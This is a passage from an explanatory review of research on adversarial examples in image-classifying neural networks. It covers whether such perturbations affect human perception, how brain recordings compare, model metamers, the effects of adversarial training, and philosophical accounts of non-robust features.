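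The bias grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 steps. At that budget in the third experiment, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations. The standardised effect size for people was 0.18, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. With hundreds of participants, this shift is statistically reliable, but it amounts to two choices in a hundred above the 50% expected by chance. Some participants may also have paid little attention, which would pull the figure towards 50%.

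In a separate test, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures at the largest of these perturbation budgets and asked what they were. People made relatively few errors, so misperception does not explain the earlier choices. The perturbation affects a choice only when the visible object doesn't help people make it.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations made with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When people chose between the two kinds of perturbation at 16 steps, they judged the self-attention version more like the target class on about 60% to 63% of trials. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges. Self-attention networks are built less like the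 visual system than convolutional ones, so similar structure is unlikely to explain why people and networks respond to the same perturbations. The researchers attribute this shared response to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that affect both.

That interpretation supports the features account, but only for a selected kind of perturbation. The researchers used groups of networks to make the images, and Nakkiran's experiments suggest that the perturbations that transfer between networks are the ones that carry predictive patterns. Perturbations that fool only one network might have no effect on people.

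### Perturbations made with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects by changing the network that guided the attack. They ran PGD on photographs from Restricted ImageNet using each of four versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

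The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds in the centre of the screen, with no noise after it, and people chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers corrected the results for careless answers by measuring how often each person missed an obvious blue circle or triangle.

At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations made with the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to report a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network barely changed people's answers. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, did no better than leaving the picture unchanged.

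The method also worked when the starting pictures were photographs from the internet and social media, with people reporting the target 55% of the time. In follow-up tests, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse, though the one in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment may have.

A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers withstand random noise up to a length of 30. Earlier findings about robust networks had led them to doubt the prevailing assumption that people would withstand any other change of that length too. The budget is large, though, compared with the L2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used for the same kind of photograph, which was a tenth of the size. Spread over an image's 150,528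 values, a change of length 30 alters a typical value by about 20 of the 255 steps. That is enough for the attack to add recognisable parts of another animal to the picture.

It is therefore unclear whether people made a mistake. If nine out of ten people no longer see a dog in a picture, it may no longer be a picture of a dog. This seems to have happened to some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this by treating a person's unhurried judgement as correct and a hurried one as the possible error. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for longer, though only up to 800 milliseconds, and the effect had not faded by then. This suggests that the attack had changed the picture's content rather than created an illusion.

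On either reading, people and robust networks responded to many of the same changes, though perturbations typically had to be about twice as long to disrupt people to the same degree.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, deny that anyone has found a true adversarial example for people. They finished the paper a few months before the two 2023 experiments appeared. They argue that adversarial examples are so troubling in networks because an attacker can make a network assign almost any image to almost any class with a tiny change. When they altered a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard ResNet-50 labelled it a crocodile. They conjecture that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile there, because people rely heavily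 on shape, which such a small change can't alter much.

By this standard, a difficult photograph is not an adversarial example, and neither is the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Optical illusions don't qualify either, because each works only with a particular arrangement of lines or from a particular viewpoint. Elsayed and colleagues show a picture of a cat that looks like a dog after the attack. They chose it because the cat already resembled a dog, and they did not use it in their experiment.

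Wichmann and Geirhos also object to how others have interpreted that experiment's main result. People had to choose between closely related options, such as broccoli and cabbage, for pictures large enough to extend into their peripheral vision. The task was so difficult that they chose correctly only about 75% of the time even without an attack. Wichmann and Geirhos accept these conditions as sensible for detecting a small effect, but say they don't test ordinary recognition.

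They say they would love to be proven wrong, and they specify the test. People would look directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The L∞ budget would be 0.01, so no pixel value would change by more than about 2.5 steps out of 255. None of the three experiments meets all these conditions.

| Experiment | Size of the change, in steps out of 255 | Viewing time | Task | Effect |
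|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | 63–71 ms | Name the object, from two related classes | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | 2 | Unlimited | Pick the more cat-like of two versions | 52% agreed with the attack |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 20 for a typical value | 200 ms | Name the animal, from nine | About 60% chose the target |

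Veerabadran and colleagues stayed within the limit, but their participants weren't naming the object. Gaziv and colleagues' participants did name it, after looking straight at it for long enough, and the attack could target unrelated animals, but the perturbations were too large. Changing every value in one of their images by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 3.9, and they used perturbations of length 30. By their measure, perturbations from the most effective network had to reach a length of about 9 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. That figure is rough because some of the scores they list for other networks lie outside the range they say they searched.

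The conjecture therefore stands, but passing the test would not distinguish people from every network. The best robust ImageNet networks still classify about 60% of images correctly when an attacker may change each value by 4/255, which is more than 0.01, so a robust network would presumably pass the test on those images. Wichmann and Geirhos, however, expect people to pass on practically any clear photograph.

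### No gradient for a person

All these experiments favour people, because nobody can compute an input gradient for a human visual system. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human perception also varies from one trial to the next and depends on what the person has just seen. So researchers can only make perturbations with networks and see whether they transfer to people.

Mądry and colleagues' robust network looked almost immune to perturbations when tested only with those made using a standard network. People also barely respond to such perturbations, but this is similarly limited evidence that they are immune to perturbations in general.

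Elsayed and colleagues recognised this in 2018 and offered two explanations for why people with enough time resisted their attack. People might be more robust, perhaps because of feedback connections in the brain. Or they might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks built on networks without such connections don't find. Gaziv and colleagues' result shows that the choice of network matters a lot. They describe their figures as lower bounds, since an attack built on a network closer to human vision might find smaller changes that work. For a fairer comparison, they compared people with a second robust network whose gradients the attack hadn't used, and this second network needed perturbations only half as long as people did.

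A model of the brain's responses can partly substitute for the missing gradients. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match the activity of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to push images towards a chosen category. People and monkeys both responded as the network predicted, but the changes to the images were far from subtle.

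There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have some adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, must have them if it makes errors on images with random noise, and people do make such errors. But the argument doesn't imply that the nearest errors are close enough to meet Wichmann and Geirhos's limit, or that people and networks would share them.

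### Brain scans

Two groups have used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to look for responses that people don't report. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each. They saw the pictures unaltered, with random noise, and with two kinds of perturbation that made a network label them "gibbon". For each picture, they indicated whether it was in the same category (animate or inanimate) as the one before.

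Average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% in every condition, with no significant differences. Activity patterns in visual areas of the brain, however, differed slightly between adversarial perturbations and random noise. Han and colleagues suggest that the early visual system registers the perturbation and that later stages correct for it.

The behavioural test was too coarse to rule out a small bias. Half of the pictures were human or animal faces, and a person who saw a face as slightly more gibbon-like would still correctly call it animate. The scans were also noisy. Brain activity for the adversarial pictures significantly resembled the network's responses to unaltered pictures, but brain activity for the unaltered pictures did not, which is hard to explain.

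In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned only three people, one of them an author. The participants viewed 40 photographs, a perturbed version of each that AlexNet mislabelled, and a matching noise image that AlexNet confidently gave the original label, each for two seconds. In all five brain regions examined, activity for the original photographs was much more similar to activity for the perturbed versions than to activity for the noise images. Brain activity therefore matched how people perceived the images rather than how AlexNet labelled them.

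A scan of this kind averages over many neurons and could miss a small effect in a few of them. Gaziv and colleagues cite recordings showing that individual sites in monkey visual cortex were unexpectedly sensitive to very small changes that robust networks had predicted. By that measure, the sites were about as easy to disturb as units in the deep layers of an adversarially trained network.

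## Do networks represent images in a way inconsistent with human vision?

People barely respond to most of the perturbations that fool standard networks. Networks may recognise objects much as people do and also use some faint patterns that people miss, or they may have learned only patterns that tend to accompany objects and not what the objects look like. Researchers can't tell which is true from behaviour alone, so they have also compared how networks and brains process images internally.

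### A "human phenomenon"

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a fundamentally "human" phenomenon. People choose the measure of similarity, such as an L∞ limit of 8/255, and that choice determines which patterns count as non-robust. Training rewards a network for using predictive patterns, even fragile ones, so its reliance on them looks strange only by a human standard that was not part of the training.

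If this is right, it limits how well anyone can explain a standard network's decisions. Researchers often smooth the images that show what influenced a network, or force them to look natural, so that people can read them more easily. Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides patterns the network uses. They argue that an explanation of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless training first builds in human preferences about which patterns to use. Ilyas described the problem to Communications of the ACM as "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

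Goodfellow and colleagues take a more critical view, comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village. The label "cat" stands for a concept people already have, and they expect a classifier to apply the label to a cat in fog or a drawing of a cat too. A classifier that relies on a pattern missing from those pictures has learned a shortcut instead of the concept.

The two sides largely agree about what networks do but disagree about whether "cat" means the animal or whatever predicts that label in the dataset. The first meaning is hard to avoid for adversarial examples, because we use people's concept of a cat to judge that the correct label is the same after the perturbation. But Ilyas and colleagues can accept this, since they explain why the network makes the error and do not claim that its answer is right.

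Their phrase "human-selected" similarity can also mislead, because the norms are only a rough guide to human perception. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its values by far more than 8 steps, yet people hardly notice.

The disagreement is easier to test by checking whether there are features that people use and networks don't. If networks differ from people only by using additional patterns, they should still depend on the features people look for.

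### Texture, shape and fine detail

The best-known evidence that networks represent images differently from people comes from a test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly go by the shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 go by the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

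The same paper questions what the test measures. Removing the background texture, while leaving the object's shape intact, raised networks' shape scores about as much as training them on "stylised" images, whose altered textures force a network to rely more on shape. Since changing the background doesn't change how a network represents shape, the score must partly reflect how much texture the test pictures contain.

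*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found no inherent texture bias in networks trained on everyday photographs. Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on each. The study therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time, for example by shuffling patches of a picture to break up its shape or filtering it to remove texture. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied heavily on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, whereas those trained on satellite images depended strongly on texture.

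The paper acknowledges that this method has problems. Shuffling leaves some shape behind and adds block-like edges that may themselves affect a network. Some of the networks may also have trained on images altered in similar ways, which would make them look less dependent on whatever the test removed. Still, it no longer seems safe to say simply that networks use texture and people use shape. A reliance on local shape would fit Springer and colleagues' proposal that many non-robust features respond to small parts of objects.

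The networks trained to classify images from fine detail alone reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although the filtered images look plain grey to people. People can see the detail at higher contrast, so it is faint rather than beyond human vision.

The success of these networks shows that the information is there, but because they had nothing else to learn from, it doesn't show that ordinary networks use it. Better evidence that they do comes from Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who found that filtering fine detail out of images made networks perform worse, according to Communications of the ACM.

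### Pictures that match only for the network

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour if they excite the eye's colour receptors equally. Vision scientists call them metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They took a photograph $x$ and a layer with activations $g(x)$, started from an image $z$ of random noise, and changed its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

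$$\frac{\|g(z) - g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

Once the activations at this layer match, those at every later layer match too, so the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues kept only images that received the right label and whose activations matched far more closely than those of random pairs of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had used almost the same search to filter their training images, but started from another photograph instead of noise.

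Many different images must produce nearly the same activations in a network. A ResNet-50, for example, reduces the 150,528 values of a typical input to 2,048 before it computes the class scores. Some loss of information is useful, because recognising a chair means ignoring the lighting and the angle. If the network ignores the same things as people, people should recognise the chair in every image that produces nearly the same activations as a photo of it.

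Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten standard image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer, almost to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels produced similar results. Training on stylised images didn't help, so texture bias can't be the whole explanation. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words showed the same pattern, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise.

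A metamer of this kind is the reverse of an adversarial example, because people can no longer recognize the picture but the network's answer stays the same. Additional predictive patterns could explain why an adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not a person's. They don't by themselves explain why the network's answer stays the same when the visible object has gone.

The second mismatch also seems to depend more on the individual network. Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard ResNet-50's late-layer metamers, and across sets of metamers, people's recognition rates closely tracked those of other networks. If the metamers had preserved strong patterns that all networks use and people miss, the other networks should have done much better than people. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often transfer between networks. However, a search starting from noise can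 end far from any photograph, where training does little to make networks agree.

People might have private metamers too. An image that matches a chair for one person's visual system might look like noise to everyone else, but nobody can compute such an image without access to that person's neurons. Feather and colleagues doubt that this defends networks, because several changes to training or design made the networks' metamers more recognisable both to people and to other networks. Recognition therefore does not require such quirks. *MAME*, a method that uses people's feedback to guide a search for metamers, may allow more direct comparisons.

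### What adversarial training changes

Tsipras and colleagues expected adversarial training to bring networks closer to human vision because it teaches them to ignore small pixel changes that people already ignore. When the researchers displayed input gradients as pictures, those of adversarially trained networks matched what people see in the photographs much better than those of standard networks. The adversarially trained networks also produced smooth transitions from one class to another, like those of image generators.

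Adversarial training may make gradients recognisable simply by favouring smoother weights. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, and a linear classifier gives them weights of 10 and −8. Weights of 1 and 1 would produce the same score for every ordinary image, since both pairs add up to 2. But an attacker can change the pixels separately, and the most that an L2 perturbation of a given size can shift the score is proportional to the length of the weight vector, which is about 12.8 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the even weights, which look smooth instead of speckled when displayed as an image.

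Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) offer this kind of explanation in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. The uneven weights in the example don't improve accuracy on ordinary images, so dropping them removes noise rather than a useful feature. A clearer gradient is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a more human concept.

Metamers provide a stronger test because people have to recognise them. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues had reported that images reconstructed from a robust network's activations look like the originals. Feather and colleagues tested this on people. People recognised late-layer metamers much more often when they came from adversarially trained networks, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. They still recognised these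 metamers less often than ordinary photographs, even though having only 16 categories to choose from made it easier to guess correctly.

More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated (0.73), but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher than the rest on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

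Networks can evidently become robust in more than one way, and not all of these ways make them more like people. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's. That network blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which avoids distortions called aliasing. The other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and had noise added to their responses during training. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) also found that standard, adversarially trained and noisy brain-inspired networks arrange images in different geometric patterns internally.

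Adversarial training may also replace one unusual sensitivity with another. It makes networks less sensitive to medium and fine detail but more sensitive to broad, gradual changes across the image. This fits their poor performance on foggy pictures, which people usually recognize easily.

Similarity to the brain on ordinary photographs also doesn't guarantee that a network represents images as humans do. Feather and colleagues' first five networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting the responses of neurons in the visual system, but their late-layer metamers were still nearly unrecognisable to humans. Across networks, recognisability had no significant relationship with scores on this benchmark.

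For this reason, Wichmann and Geirhos warn against ranking models of vision on a single scale, and they recommend comparing which images people and networks get wrong. If a person and a network each label 90% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the images, so only agreement above that level indicates a similar method. In 2023 they judged deep networks to be promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

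### Hidden shapes in ordinary perturbations

The gap between networks and human vision may look wider than it is because a single network's perturbation is so noisy. To reduce the noise, Menn and colleagues took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, made ten slightly noisy copies of each, and computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks. Averaging the 2,700 perturbations for a photograph often revealed the outline of the object in it.

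They enhanced these averages for viewing and asked people which of the 20 classes each one came from. For an early form of PGD, the only attack tested on people, they answered correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A VGG-16 network that had not been used to make the perturbations identified the class of 56.0% of the averages, but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single ResNet-50.

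In what Menn and colleagues call the masking effect, the perturbation is a faint negative of the object, and adding it to the photograph reduces the contrast of the parts that identify the class. Targeted attacks sometimes produced the opposite, a "generation effect" that added parts of another class. Averaged perturbations made a Siamese cat's fur more orange and its stripes stronger when the target was "tiger", and gave a hen a larger, redder crest when the target was "cock".

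The next table shows how four test networks performed after Menn and colleagues added untargeted perturbations of 0.02 per pixel value, about 5 steps out of 255. The ranges in the last two rows cover three attack methods.

| Perturbation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| From one ResNet-50 | 63.3% |
| Averaged over 270 networks | 13.2% |
| Averaged, applied only to the object | 32.2–37.0% |
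| Averaged, applied only to the background | 60.6–69.0% |

Changing the object did much more damage than changing the background, although the object covered a smaller area. This suggests that the networks rely mostly on the object, as people do.

But averaging keeps only what many networks have in common, so it may not reveal what fools any one of them. The ResNet-50 was also one of the four test networks. If its perturbations had defeated only that network, the average across the four would have been about 61%, close to the 63.3% in the table. Most of what made those perturbations effective may therefore have been specific to the ResNet-50, like the perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer.

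Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features also help explain D_det, the set of perturbed, wrongly labelled images from which networks learned to classify ordinary photographs. The masking effect can't explain this alone, because a network can't learn what a frog looks like from weakened signs of a dog. The generation effect could, but it was clear only between similar classes, and D_det includes pairs as unlike as horse and ship. For a change as large as car to snake, different networks added different features, which cancelled out in the average.

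### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Human vision might also be less robust on the inside than people's answers suggest. The recordings that Gaziv and colleagues cite come from Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They studied the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque, a late stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each electrode recorded from a small site, and for each of 21 sites they measured how far a perturbation could move its response:

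$$\tilde s(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r(x) - r(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the site's response and $\sigma$ is how much that response normally varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes a site's response, measured in electrical spikes per second, comparable to that of a unit in a network.

They couldn't compute a gradient for the monkey, so they trained a network to imitate the sites and attacked the network instead. Each day they showed the monkey the resulting images for 100 milliseconds apiece, retrained the network on the new responses and made better perturbations. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of perturbations with an L2 length of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. The final measurements are lower limits because a more accurate network might have led to perturbations with larger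 effects.

In a standard ResNet-50, units in the last layer before the class scores were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The adversarially trained networks also faced a harder test, because the attack used their own gradients and tried 100 random starting points.

The sites responded even to perturbations of length 1, which is less than changing one pixel from black to white. In a separate test, people asked whether two pictures were identical detected such changes 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a length of about 4, a picture from the class that a site normally responded to least could produce as strong a response as one from the class it responded to most. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the class that normally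 produced the strongest response. The altered pictures usually didn't look like that class.

Guo and colleagues ask how vision can seem so robust when individual neurons are so sensitive. People's recognition may be more fragile than anyone has shown, or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons or in a later area. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measured neurons rather than the monkey's choices. The sample was also small, and a perturbation designed for one site may hardly affect a decision that depends on thousands of sites.

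The results still narrow the gap between brains and robust networks. When Guo and colleagues chose a network to imitate the sites, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came first in all three comparisons: it had the most similar overall pattern of responses, predicted individual sites best, and produced the perturbations that transferred best to them.

### Neither signal nor noise

A pattern that people never notice may still be worth using. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that some non-robust features might be artefacts, which he defines as systematic, reproducible patterns created by an interaction between an instrument and the world. In his view, the debate has overlooked this possibility, since critics treat these features as noise and defenders treat them as patterns inherent in the data.

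The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that it did, while one who does can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

Buckner's second example is closer to machine learning. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heart recording, it could help a doctor time the beats but cause a serious mistake if someone used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage.

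Non-robust features could be similar by-products of the way networks process images. The D_det experiment cannot rule this out. A network that learned to recognise the overshoot would also do well on new signals, because every sudden jump produces an overshoot.

Buckner gives equal weight to the possibility that networks detect real patterns that people can't. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Those contrasts are in the feathers, so a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it.

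He connects this to an old problem about which properties science should study. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people find some similarities natural because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, and that a mature science could do without this instinct. If so, the human sense of similarity is a useful starting point but doesn't settle whether a pattern is real.

Buckner recommends separating artefacts from inherent patterns by finding out which network designs and settings produce which features. Researchers did this for image generators, tracing the faint checkerboard pattern that often appeared in their pictures to the step size of one operation. He also suggests looking for the same feature with several very different methods, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Agreement between similar networks is weaker evidence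 because they may share an artefact. Researchers can discard some features at once, such as Goh's mixture of a robust, predictive feature with a fragile, useless one, because the robust part alone predicts at least as well.

### Three meanings of "genuine"

Buckner's distinction helps explain why researchers can accept the same experiments and still disagree about whether non-robust features are genuine. "Genuine" can mean that a pattern predicts the label on new data, that it remains useful across datasets and training methods, or that the object itself causes it.

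If most of the ship photographs in a collection came from one camera whose sensor leaves a faint stripe, the stripe would predict "ship" in new photographs from the same sources. In that sense it is a genuine feature, but it would fail on photographs from other cameras, and it has nothing to do with ships. By contrast, whiskers, which Springer and colleagues give as an example of a fragile feature, should help to identify cats in almost any collection of clear photographs.

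Ilyas and colleagues have good evidence that non-robust features are predictive, since networks trained on D_det classified new photographs far better than chance. The evidence that these features are stable is mixed. The same networks did about as well on CIFAR-10.1, but that set closely resembles CIFAR-10 and may share many of its accidental patterns. The features also lost more than half their usefulness when Li and colleagues changed the training method.

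Hardly any of the evidence concerns causes. To test whether an object causes a pattern, researchers would have to change the object while keeping the camera, background and image processing the same, then check whether the pattern changed. Menn and colleagues' separation of object and background comes closest, but finding a pattern on the object doesn't show that the object caused it, because a stripe produced by the camera would cross the ship as well as the sea.

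Even with a causal connection, a network could use the pattern incorrectly. The pitch of a train's horn falls as the train passes. This drop is predictive, occurs with every train and is caused by the train's motion, but it misleads a listener who thinks the horn itself has changed.
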